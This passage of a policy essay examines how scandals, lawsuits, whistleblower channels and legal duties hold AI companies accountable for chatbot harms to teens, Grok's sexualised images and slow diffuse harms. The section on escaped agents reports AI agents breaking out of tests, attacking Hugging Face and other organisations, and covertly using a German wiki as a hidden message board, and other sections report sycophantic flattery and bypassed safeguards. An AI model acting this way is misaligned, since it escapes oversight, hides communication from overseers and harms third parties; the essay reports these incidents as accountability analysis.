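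The leaked guidelines had also allowed Meta's chatbots to generate false medical information and to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Those rules affected users of every age, but Hawley and the attorneys general focused on the children.

### The states against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI, and eight more followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states filed separately but used the same lawyers and large identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe when it was not. Most of their examples involve physical danger. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped or failed to discourage people who were considering suicide or violence.

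The states also allege much more diffuse harms. They accuse OpenAI of damaging users' critical thinking, and of using flattery and imitated emotion to keep people talking and make them dependent. Consumer protection law may be a convenient way to raise such claims, because a state can try to prove that the company misled its customers without having to measure how dependent they became. But if the states won only on deception, OpenAI could correct the misleading claim by no longer calling its product "safe", without making the product any less flattering.

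Attorneys general from both parties have sued OpenAI. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general sued Meta in 2023, and that seven of the eight who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans. The October suits therefore looked partisan, which might have made it harder to build wide support. Oregon and California, which both have Democratic attorneys general, sued in November. Texas has also sued both OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that the chatbot is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

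Oregon is suing OpenAI for at least $2.035 billion and stronger safeguards. No particular incident in the state led to the suit, Attorney General Dan Rayfield said, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). He was responding to incidents around the country and to a worry that technology was outpacing consumer protection. A scandal can therefore lead an official to sue without a local incident, which helps when a harm is spread thinly over many places.

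OpenAI says in its defence that it has already acted. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations and can link a teenager's account to a parent's. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations in the eight October suits may date from before then. The states doubt that the new version is any less dangerous. Oregon alleges that young users can easily get around the safeguards, and that the teen version did not alert parents when a child asked about suicide or eating disorders. Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the teen version's protections did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until it had a safe product for teenagers.

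No court has ruled on these claims. If they are true, two years of lawsuits and bad publicity have not fully solved even the problem that caused the scandal.

OpenAI has also asked for rules that cover the whole industry. Meta similarly urged competitors to adopt the safety measures it had accepted in its August 2026 settlement with the states. A company that has to adopt a safeguard would like its rivals to adopt it too. Such appeals could extend discipline to companies that weren't involved in the scandal, although a company may also call for general rules to delay specific ones.

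### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in ordinary photographs. Grok posted the results publicly. The victims could find the evidence under their own pictures, so exposing the practice took no leak or undercover reporter.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, so not every image was a fake of a real person who had objected. Even if only a small share were, the number of such fakes would still be very large.

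On 9 January X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate images in replies, which angered critics further. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a few weeks. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened one on 14 January. That day X said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January.

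The fix was partial. In early February, reporters at Reuters asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and one another, and told it that the people shown had not consented. Grok's public account on X no longer produced such images in large numbers, but the separate chatbot complied with 45 of the reporters' first 55 requests.

The scandal sped up measures that other people had already drafted, as Snowden's disclosures had done with the GDPR. In 2025, Britain's Parliament had made it an offence to create intimate images of people without their consent, but the government had not yet brought the offence into force. The following January, ministers announced that they would do so and would also ban tools designed to undress people in photographs. The US Senate unanimously passed a bill, which it had also passed in 2024, to let victims sue those who make or share such images.

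The British measures also apply to tools that had nothing to do with the scandal, so they could reduce a more diffuse harm. A woman who stops posting photographs because of what strangers might do with them is also harmed, and there may be many more such women than women who appear in the images. Whether they feel any safer depends on enforcement against small, obscure apps, which have less to fear from bad publicity than X does.

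### Agents that left their test environments

In the third group of cases, the companies disclosed some of the failures themselves. OpenAI announced that in July 2026 its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The nonprofits cite this attack in their lawsuit. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

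OpenAI was less forthcoming about another incident. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company's agents treated a little-used German programming wiki as a private message board for about two months. Independent researchers called the Nightingale collective counted more than 15,000 edits by the agents. The wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June. The agents stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site, which the researchers took as a sign that the company had found out.

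OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and it had refused to answer. OpenAI argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents, and it promised to publish its own framework.

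The difference between the two cases suggests a limit to voluntary disclosure. Hugging Face had discovered the attack on its own and told OpenAI, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret for long. The wiki's moderators could see strange edits but could not easily prove who was behind them.

Outside reviewers got only a partial view of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. It gave them a few days at its offices and let them examine roughly the week around the breach, which excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for future access. In Bovens's terms, OpenAI explained itself to a forum that could not impose consequences.

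California has more power but says it has also struggled to get answers. It sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The state alleges in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mostly with already public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

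A month earlier, OpenAI had said its review of misbehaving models had found nothing close to the July attack. Both statements can be true if most of the 80 incidents were minor, but neither the state nor the public can check whether they were without the records.

California's suit addresses diffuse harm more directly than the other states' cases. The state argues that governments, businesses and ordinary people should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. That cost could be a few dollars a year per household and never appear on a bill. California relies on the same legal theories as the nonprofits that sued four days earlier, but it can also seek civil penalties. It does not have to prove a catastrophe, since it can point to attacks that have already happened.

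In Europe, the European Commission's AI Office first asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Among other things, it asked whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January, but the Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

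The companies have a plausible legal defence because the EU's AI Act exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such incidents. If the exemption applies, the Commission might be unable to punish some of the year's best-documented AI failures, however much publicity they received.

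### How the three groups compare

| | Chatbots and young users | Grok images | Escaped agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who exposed the problem | Families, and Reuters with a leaked document | Victims and other users of X | OpenAI and Anthropic, then Reuters and outside researchers |
| Early changes | Limits for teenagers within about two weeks of the leak | Limits on image editing within about three weeks | A promise to publish a reporting framework |
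| Official action | State suits, still undecided | Temporary blocks, investigations and new laws | State suits, still undecided, and possible EU proceedings |
| Related diffuse harm | Dependence on chatbots | Fear of posting photographs | Security costs for everyone |

The companies changed their products fastest when outsiders could reproduce the failure. A reporter could ask Grok for an image, or pose as a teenager in a chat, and publish the result the same day. Outsiders cannot rerun OpenAI's internal tests, so they have to rely on the company's account of what has changed.

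All three scandals also began with news of something that had happened to particular people or organisations, rather than with the diffuse harms in the last row.

### Studies that led to no scandal

Researchers have good evidence for some harms that no authority has punished. In an experiment led by Hamsa Bastani, nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those who used an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than those who had none, but 17 percent worse when they later took an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the loss.

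The evidence of causation in this experiment is stronger than in most scandals, because the researchers decided at random which classes got the chatbot. The findings first appeared in 2024 and received plenty of press coverage, but no scandal followed. Even the students had thought they were learning normally.

OpenAI responded to the general worry without a lawsuit forcing it to. In July 2025 it added a study mode that guides students with questions. But students can switch the mode off whenever they want the answer, and those who need it most are probably the most likely to do so.

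The evidence on dependence is weaker. In a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who spent more time on it each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but not how long people used it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. OpenAI helped to produce and publish the study, so critics could hardly accuse it of hiding the results, as they had accused Exxon.

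### Whether the fixes reach other users

Age checks and parental controls don't protect adults, who make up most of ChatGPT's users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Teenagers lose the protections when they turn 18, even if they are still attached.

California's 2025 law on companion chatbots shows how attention to the worst cases can narrow a remedy. An earlier draft would have barred companies from using unpredictable rewards, as slot machines do, to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that provision. The final law requires companies to have a procedure for users of any age who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children to take breaks. It helps adults in a crisis but does little about ordinary overuse.

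Some fixes have reached all ChatGPT users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Users had posted examples online. In August, OpenAI added break reminders. In October, two months after the Raine family sued, it changed ChatGPT's main model to handle distress and emotional reliance better. OpenAI estimated that this cut unsatisfactory replies about emotional reliance by around 80 percent.

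That is a large improvement if the estimate is right, and it applied to adults as well as teenagers. The timing suggests that the lawsuits and publicity at least hastened it. But OpenAI measured whether ChatGPT's replies met the company's own guidelines. A chatbot could encourage people in every conversation to see their friends and still take up three hours of their evening.

Customers may also resist a fix that works. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the Raine case, with a less warm successor in August 2025, many users were upset at losing what they described as a friend. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. Some of the company's most loyal customers were resisting the scandal's pressure to make the chatbot less of a companion.

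On this evidence, scandals over teenagers have probably made chatbots safer for adults in a crisis. Whether they have reduced everyday dependence is much less clear. OpenAI could test this by randomly assigning adults to the older or newer version for several months, then comparing how much each group used the chatbot and how often they saw other people. The company has the users and data to do this, but no scandal has yet forced it to run such a test or publish the result.

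## Whether whistleblower channels work better

If OpenAI ran such a test and disliked the result, some of its employees would know. An employee can take a hidden finding to a regulator without first interesting a reporter or angering the public. A whistleblower channel might therefore reveal slow harms that never cause a scandal.

For a whistleblower channel to work, someone inside the company has to notice the problem, decide that speaking up is worth the risk, and choose whom to tell. That person has to believe them, and someone with power over the company has to act.

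### Where reports fail

Employees are good at noticing fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17 percent of them. Auditors exposed 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7 percent, although finding fraud was part of their job. But while a bookkeeper can recognise a false invoice on sight, engineers at an AI developer would not notice that students were learning less unless the company had measured it.

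Employees who speak up risk retaliation. In 82 percent of the fraud cases with a named employee, that person claimed to have lost the job, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, which they drew at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Between 57 and 67 percent of these whistleblowers suffered retaliation, a range that allows for cases in which the sources were unclear. At least 20 percent lost their jobs unjustly, and at least 13 percent received death threats.

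At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers had a moral motive, and a third or more also seemed to hold a grudge. Because whistleblowers have a reason to present themselves well, the researchers compared several accounts of each case before judging their motives.

All 30 whistleblowers had got somebody to listen, and most became well known. The sample leaves out people who gave up or never spoke, so it can't show how often fear keeps insiders quiet. The retaliation figure could also be too high, because retaliation helps to make a case famous, or too low, because the harshest treatment may have silenced people before anyone heard of them.

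Half of the 30 whistleblowers first told someone inside their organisation, but by their last report at least 83 percent had gone outside it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, by a journalist who worked on the Snowden documents, similarly reports that almost all whistleblowers try an official channel before they approach the press. A leak to a newspaper is therefore often a sign that a quieter channel has failed.

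Official channels can fail because they have too few staff to read the reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, and its whistleblower office had only 30 to 50 employees to sort through them. The SEC paid awards to 47 people that year, but these numbers don't give a success rate, since cases take years and two people sent more than 14,000 of the tips. In Beri and Baker's sample, at least 40 percent of the whistleblowers were discouraged because they doubted that anyone would act, almost as many as feared retaliation.

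When whistleblowing leads to action, the effects may not last. In at least 67 percent of the cases, someone had already blown the whistle on the same organisation, and in at least 53 percent someone did so again later. The repeated cases may mean that whistleblowing does little to discipline organisations, but they may also reflect the organisations' size. Most had more than 10,000 employees, and an employer that large would probably have several whistleblowers over the decades even if it learned from each one.

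### Paying people to report

Rewards make employees more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, an American who knows of fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Dyck and his colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, but the reward is the most likely reason for so large a gap.

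Rewards also seem to prevent fraud. The economist Jetson Leder-Luis examined four whistleblower suits over Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Companies paid about $1.9 billion to settle them, and Leder-Luis estimated that the government saved roughly ten times as much because the overbilling stopped. He chose major successes, so an average suit probably saves much less. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee studied the reward programme that Congress created at the SEC in 2010. They estimated that accounting fraud became 12 to 22 percent less likely at companies newly exposed to the programme, relative to companies for which it changed little.

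The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their tips. Beri and Baker recommend at least that much for AI, because insiders at leading developers give up unusually well-paid careers. They acknowledge that experiments have had mixed results on whether money weakens people's moral motives.

A percentage of a small penalty would not persuade many people, however. Take an engineer with $2 million in company shares who sees a 60 percent chance of losing them by speaking up. The expected loss is $1.2 million. If the report has a 5 percent chance of leading to a penalty, and the reward is 20 percent of it, the penalty must reach $120 million before the reward covers the risk:

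0.05 × 0.20 × $120 million = $1.2 million

The maximum penalty under SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, is $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Conduct that breaks no rule leads to no penalty, so a whistleblower entitled to 20 percent of the penalty would receive no reward. Rewards therefore work best against fraud and offer nothing to an insider who knows of a slow, lawful harm.

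### Insiders at AI companies

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, risking nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They campaign for stronger laws, but their account also provides evidence against their own view of scandals, because bad publicity protected Kokotajlo when the law offered him very little.

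In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They explained that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, whereas "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet ...". They asked companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and for the freedom to go public if those routes failed. LawAI thinks the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements helped convince lawmakers that new legislation was necessary.

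Retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is itself a warning to the remaining employees.

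In another dispute, a court may decide whether xAI illegally fired an engineer who had raised safety concerns. Devin Kim, who joined xAI in 2024, sued the company and its owner, SpaceX, in June 2026. He claims that his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected safety measures for Grok and fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. Neither company immediately responded to a request for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). By the time he sued, Kim had become president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

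The wording of Kim's complaint shows how existing law shapes what insiders say. His main worry was that AI endangers humanity, which does not in itself violate any law. In the lawsuit, he instead argues that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", such as discrimination. An employee worried about a harm that would involve no unlawful acts could not make that argument.

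Some insiders still prefer to talk to reporters. OpenAI employees talked to Reuters about the German programming wiki in 2026, nearly two years after the company published a whistleblower policy and after California's new protections took effect.

### What the law covers

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It protects employees who report a danger of catastrophe, meaning a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also protects employees who report that a developer has broken SB 53. But it covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so someone in marketing would have to rely on older laws. Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, and large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel.

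These limits exclude almost every diffuse harm. The imaginary pricing tool would overcharge 50 million people by $1 billion in total, but it would not damage any property, and the loss would not result from a single incident. California's lawmakers were focused on other dangers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which gave the governor expert advice, supported whistleblower protection but left AI's effects on work outside its scope.

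The European Union's rules are broader. Its 2019 Whistleblowing Directive protects people who learn of a breach of EU law through their work, including contractors and trainees. In November 2025 the European Commission opened a secure tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act, and since August 2026 the directive has explicitly covered such reports. Whistleblowers may go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks to society as a whole, so an employee who knew that a company had ignored a slow harm might be able to report a breach. No court has tested how far the duty to assess these risks extends.

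The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. The leading proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect employees and contractors who report any violation of federal law connected with AI. It would also protect those who report a company's failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. A company that retaliated would have to reinstate the person and pay double the lost wages, but the bill offers no cash reward for reporting.

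For decades, US law has protected federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger", so courts have already interpreted the phrase. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told the Washington Post that too few officers were patrolling federal parks and a busy parkway near the capital. She lost her job the following year. In her case, a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may come and how serious it would be. A harm in the near future is more "specific" than one in the distant future.

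Chambers won her job back in 2011. Her case is encouraging in one respect, because she had warned of a general rise in accidents and crime and could not have named the future victims. But a danger that builds up over 15 years would do badly on timing. Many diffuse harms also fall outside safety, health and national security. Emotional dependence on chatbots might count as a danger to health, but a shortage of entry-level jobs or reliable news would not. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that such wording might not clearly cover AI's power to persuade people either.

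Grassley's bill falls under the Senate's health, education and labour committee, whose chairman received a letter of support from 22 groups, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons tried a faster route by proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). Congress had not approved a final text by early December.

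The other federal proposal could leave some insiders with less protection than they have now. In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would protect people who report violations of federal AI law, but *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, does not mention dangers that are lawful. The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum lists SB 53 among the laws most likely to be affected. General employment laws, such as the ones Kim is relying on, would stay in force. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that the draft soon met opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

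| | Status in early December 2026 | Who could report | What they could report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Employees who handle serious safety risks | Danger of a catastrophe, or breaches of SB 53 |
| EU directive and AI Act | In force | Anyone who learns of a breach through work | Breaches of EU law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill in the Senate | Employees and contractors, past and present | Breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
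| Great American AI Act | Draft | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal AI law |

### Contracts, shares and outside testers

Small details in a law's wording decide many whistleblower cases. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of listed companies who reported fraud, but officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints. Many of the dismissed complaints came from people who worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, cite that history in a clause-by-clause critique of Grassley's bill, which they support.

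They object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond". A whistleblower would have to show that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. The company could point to almost any response, such as a new committee, and argue that the whistleblower had no protection.

Confidentiality agreements may also deter employees from reporting. The bill would stop a company from enforcing one against someone who had made a protected report, but an employee still deciding whether to report may not know that. SEC rules go further by forbidding companies to impose agreements that discourage people from contacting the commission, even if no one stays silent as a result. In the 2024 fiscal year, one company paid an $18 million penalty under those rules.

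Contracts can be effective at silencing former employees. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published a critical memoir, Meta used an arbitration clause to stop her from promoting it. Transformer reports that at a public event in London in November 2025, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation came near Facebook.

Shares give AI companies more power over employees than an ordinary salary would. Self-reported figures in the critique put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Suppose a company fires an engineer who earns $280,000 a year in salary and $280,000 in shares, and who is due another $1 million in shares later. The engineer wins in court a year after being fired. If the judge counted only salary, the engineer would receive $560,000 in double back pay after losing $1.56 million.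 Gitau and colleagues think courts would probably return shares that an employee had already earned, but the law on shares due later is unsettled. They want the bill to mention equity.

The bill also leaves out many outside testers, because it defines an employer as someone who pays for a person's work. Researchers like those from METR and Redwood who examined the attack on Hugging Face would have no clear protection unless OpenAI had paid them.

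Companies can fill some of these gaps voluntarily. OpenAI published its whistleblower policy in October 2024, three months after insiders complained that its agreements seemed to require them to get permission before speaking to regulators. OpenAI denied ever barring such contact. Transformer criticises the policy for giving few specific guarantees and for sending reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Anthropic was about to publish its own policy in December 2025, apparently without a scandal prompting it. Another AI company, which Transformer does not name, sent a cease-and-desist letter to a group campaigning for such policies.

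Employees can learn where to report concerns from a published policy, but outsiders can't judge a channel without knowing how many people use it and what happens to their reports. OpenAI had not promised to release those figures when Transformer examined its policy.

### What Frances Haugen could show

The most important test of whistleblowing against a diffuse harm took place at Facebook. Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on misinformation there, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in May 2021. She gave them to the SEC, Congress and the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing stories about them that September. One slide read: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

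Haugen had no law to cite against making teenagers feel worse about their bodies, so her complaints to the SEC accused Facebook of misleading investors about what it knew. This gave her a recognised violation to report and the protection of securities law, but it made the case about shareholders rather than children's health.

Facebook replied that the slide referred to girls who already had body image problems. On 11 of the 12 subjects in the research, such as loneliness, more of the girls who were struggling thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. Both sides relied on what teenagers believed about themselves. The documents proved the company had seen a warning, but they couldn't show how the same girls would have felt without Instagram.

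Insiders can sometimes provide that missing comparison, because technology companies constantly run experiments on their users. Court filings that became public in November 2025 describe a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and later called its method flawed, and participants may have reported feeling better because they expected to. Still, the study gave Meta evidence about cause and effect that no outsider had. Lawyers obtained it through a lawsuit, but an employee with access to the study could have disclosed it years earlier.

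An insider is especially valuable when the victims can't see the harm. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2018 complaint that Facebook let employers show job advertisements only to men. "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing," said a lawyer for the people who complained. Each woman lost a few chances to apply for a job and had no way to notice. An employee could have read the settings and reported them, and discrimination law gave authorities a rule to enforce. Whistleblower channels suit diffuse harms of this kind well, because the company's records contain the proof and an authority can act on it.

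### Whether proof of knowledge is enough

Defenders of whistleblowing could reply that Haugen did not need to prove how Instagram had affected a generation. Proof that a company knew of a danger can turn a diffuse harm into a scandal or a lawsuit, and others can then prove the harm itself. Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram within two weeks of the first stories. State attorneys general opened an investigation that November, sued in 2023 and won the $17 billion settlement in 2026.

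The law gives this reply some support. A state that sues a company for deception may not have to measure the harm, and internal documents are ideal evidence of what the company knew. The Brown & Williamson leak helped the states in a similar way when they sued the tobacco industry.

It is hard to tell how much Haugen contributed to the result. Attorneys general from 44 states and territories had urged Facebook in May 2021 to abandon the children's app, four months before the stories appeared. Proof that Exxon knew about climate change was also not enough to change American climate policy, whereas Meta's critics had the help of state attorneys general who were ready to sue.

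Haugen also used several routes at once. The SEC could examine whether Facebook had misled investors, but it had no power to make Instagram safer. Newspaper stories reached parents and legislators, who could demand a change even where Facebook had broken no rule. Official channels are less suited to lawful harm because most of them lead to agencies that enforce existing rules. Grassley's bill would protect employees who went to Congress, which can write new rules, but not those who went to the press.

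Companies can respond to whistleblowing by limiting their own research into harms. In September 2025, current and former Meta employees gave Congress documents about research on children who used the company's virtual reality products. They alleged that after Haugen's disclosures, Meta's lawyers had begun to screen, edit and sometimes block studies of sensitive subjects. Meta called the account false and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since 2022. If the employees were right, Meta's response to Haugen left later whistleblowers with less evidence to disclose.

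## Legal duties that do not wait for a scandal

If a company stops studying a harm, its employees have nothing to report. But a law can require the company to look for the harm, or to let someone else look, even if nobody has complained.

The political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) named the two approaches in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, a study of how the US Congress supervises government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress on its own initiative examines a sample of what agencies do, for example by holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups ways to complain and steps in when they do. Scandals, lawsuits and whistleblowers' reports work like fire alarms, while a yearly audit is a patrol.

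McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress had good reasons to prefer alarms to patrols. Legislators on patrol spend much of their time on agencies that have done nothing wrong, and they miss many violations because they check only a sample. Someone who complains points to a particular problem and does the work of finding it. Complaints also show legislators what people want from a vaguely worded law. Cameron and Gordon (2021) point out in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* that officials who expect an alarm may behave better.

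All of this assumes that the people who lose will notice and complain. In Cameron and Gordon's example of biased complaints, students tell their professor when a teaching assistant grades them unexpectedly low, but never when the grade is unexpectedly high. A student whose chatbot writes a good essay won't complain either. Officials may also stop listening to people who warn them too often.

McCubbins and Schwartz conceded that alarms favour individuals and organised groups over the public at large, but did not think this was necessarily a fault. It is a serious fault when harm is diffuse, because the public is the victim. In the version published in *Accountability Reconsidered* (2023), Cameron and Gordon conclude that alarms about politicians sometimes help voters but are a distant second-best to a fully informed electorate.

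### Finding the harm

Lawmakers could use several kinds of patrol, each of which helps at a different point between hidden conduct and changed behaviour. A duty to report incidents helps with exposure, because a company must tell an authority what went wrong before a journalist finds out. Independent audits also help with exposure and let someone check the company's account. OpenAI chose what to show the researchers it invited to examine the Hugging Face attack, whereas a law can give an auditor a right of access.

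Experts rate both tools highly. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 specialists in fields from weapons to democratic processes about 27 ways to reduce large-scale risks. They rated incident reporting, outside audits before release and risk assessments before release especially highly. These ratings were predictions, since hardly any developer had yet been under such a duty.

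Neither tool can prove that a product caused a slow harm. Outside researchers need data to do that. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give approved researchers data for studying risks to society, including to public debate and mental health. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Legislators wrote the Act with social media, online shops and search engines in mind, so it is uncertain how much of a chatbot's use it covers. With similar access to chatbot records, and students' consent, researchers could compare each student's chatbot use with their later test results.

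Researchers also need a baseline from regular measurements of the whole population. Governments already collect these for unemployment and, in many countries, for reading and mathematics. They could add questions about AI. New York State tried a simple version in March 2025, when it added a box to its mass layoff form for employers to tick if AI or other automation had contributed. No employer ticked it in the first months. Employers gain nothing by blaming AI for a layoff, and the form does not cover jobs that a company never advertised.

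A bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would go further by requiring large employers to report both the jobs they cut and the jobs they left unfilled because of AI. That would count some of the graduates nobody hired, but it would still rely on employers to say why they hadn't hired them. Employers would find it harder to manipulate a survey that recorded hiring and AI use separately, with researchers working out the connection.

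### Making the harm cost something

Disclosure rules can also cover harms that never cost a company anything. American rules require companies to disclose only risks that matter to investors, a standard called financial materiality. Impact materiality also covers risks to the people a company's activities affect, even if those risks never affect its finances. A rule that requires companies to disclose both kinds of risk uses double materiality. Allmendinger and colleagues recommend double materiality because they found almost no social system harms in American filings.

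The EU has applied double materiality to corporate sustainability reports since the 2024 financial year. Its standards cover ten topics, such as climate change, workers and consumers, but none specifically addresses AI. In December 2025, after companies complained about the cost, EU negotiators agreed to limit the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. The largest developers are above both limits. But even a perfect report would only help expose harms, because an investor who read that a chatbot was weakening students' skills might see no reason to sell the shares.

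A levy can charge companies without anyone proving who injured whom. American vaccine makers pay a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, and the money goes into a compensation fund that has paid out more than $5 billion since 1988. If a child suffers a listed injury within the listed time after vaccination, the family does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it. The fund pays unless the government shows another cause.

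The vaccine fund can presume causation because the listed injuries are rare and usually follow vaccination within days or weeks. A fund that presumed AI was to blame whenever a graduate could not find work would have to pay nearly every unemployed graduate. A government could instead charge for the total harm. In the earlier example, a product causes 10,000 of 110,000 illnesses, at $100,000 each. A $1 billion levy could pay every patient about $9,090 or fund treatment and research. No patient would have to prove anything, but somebody would still have to measure the 10,000 extra cases.

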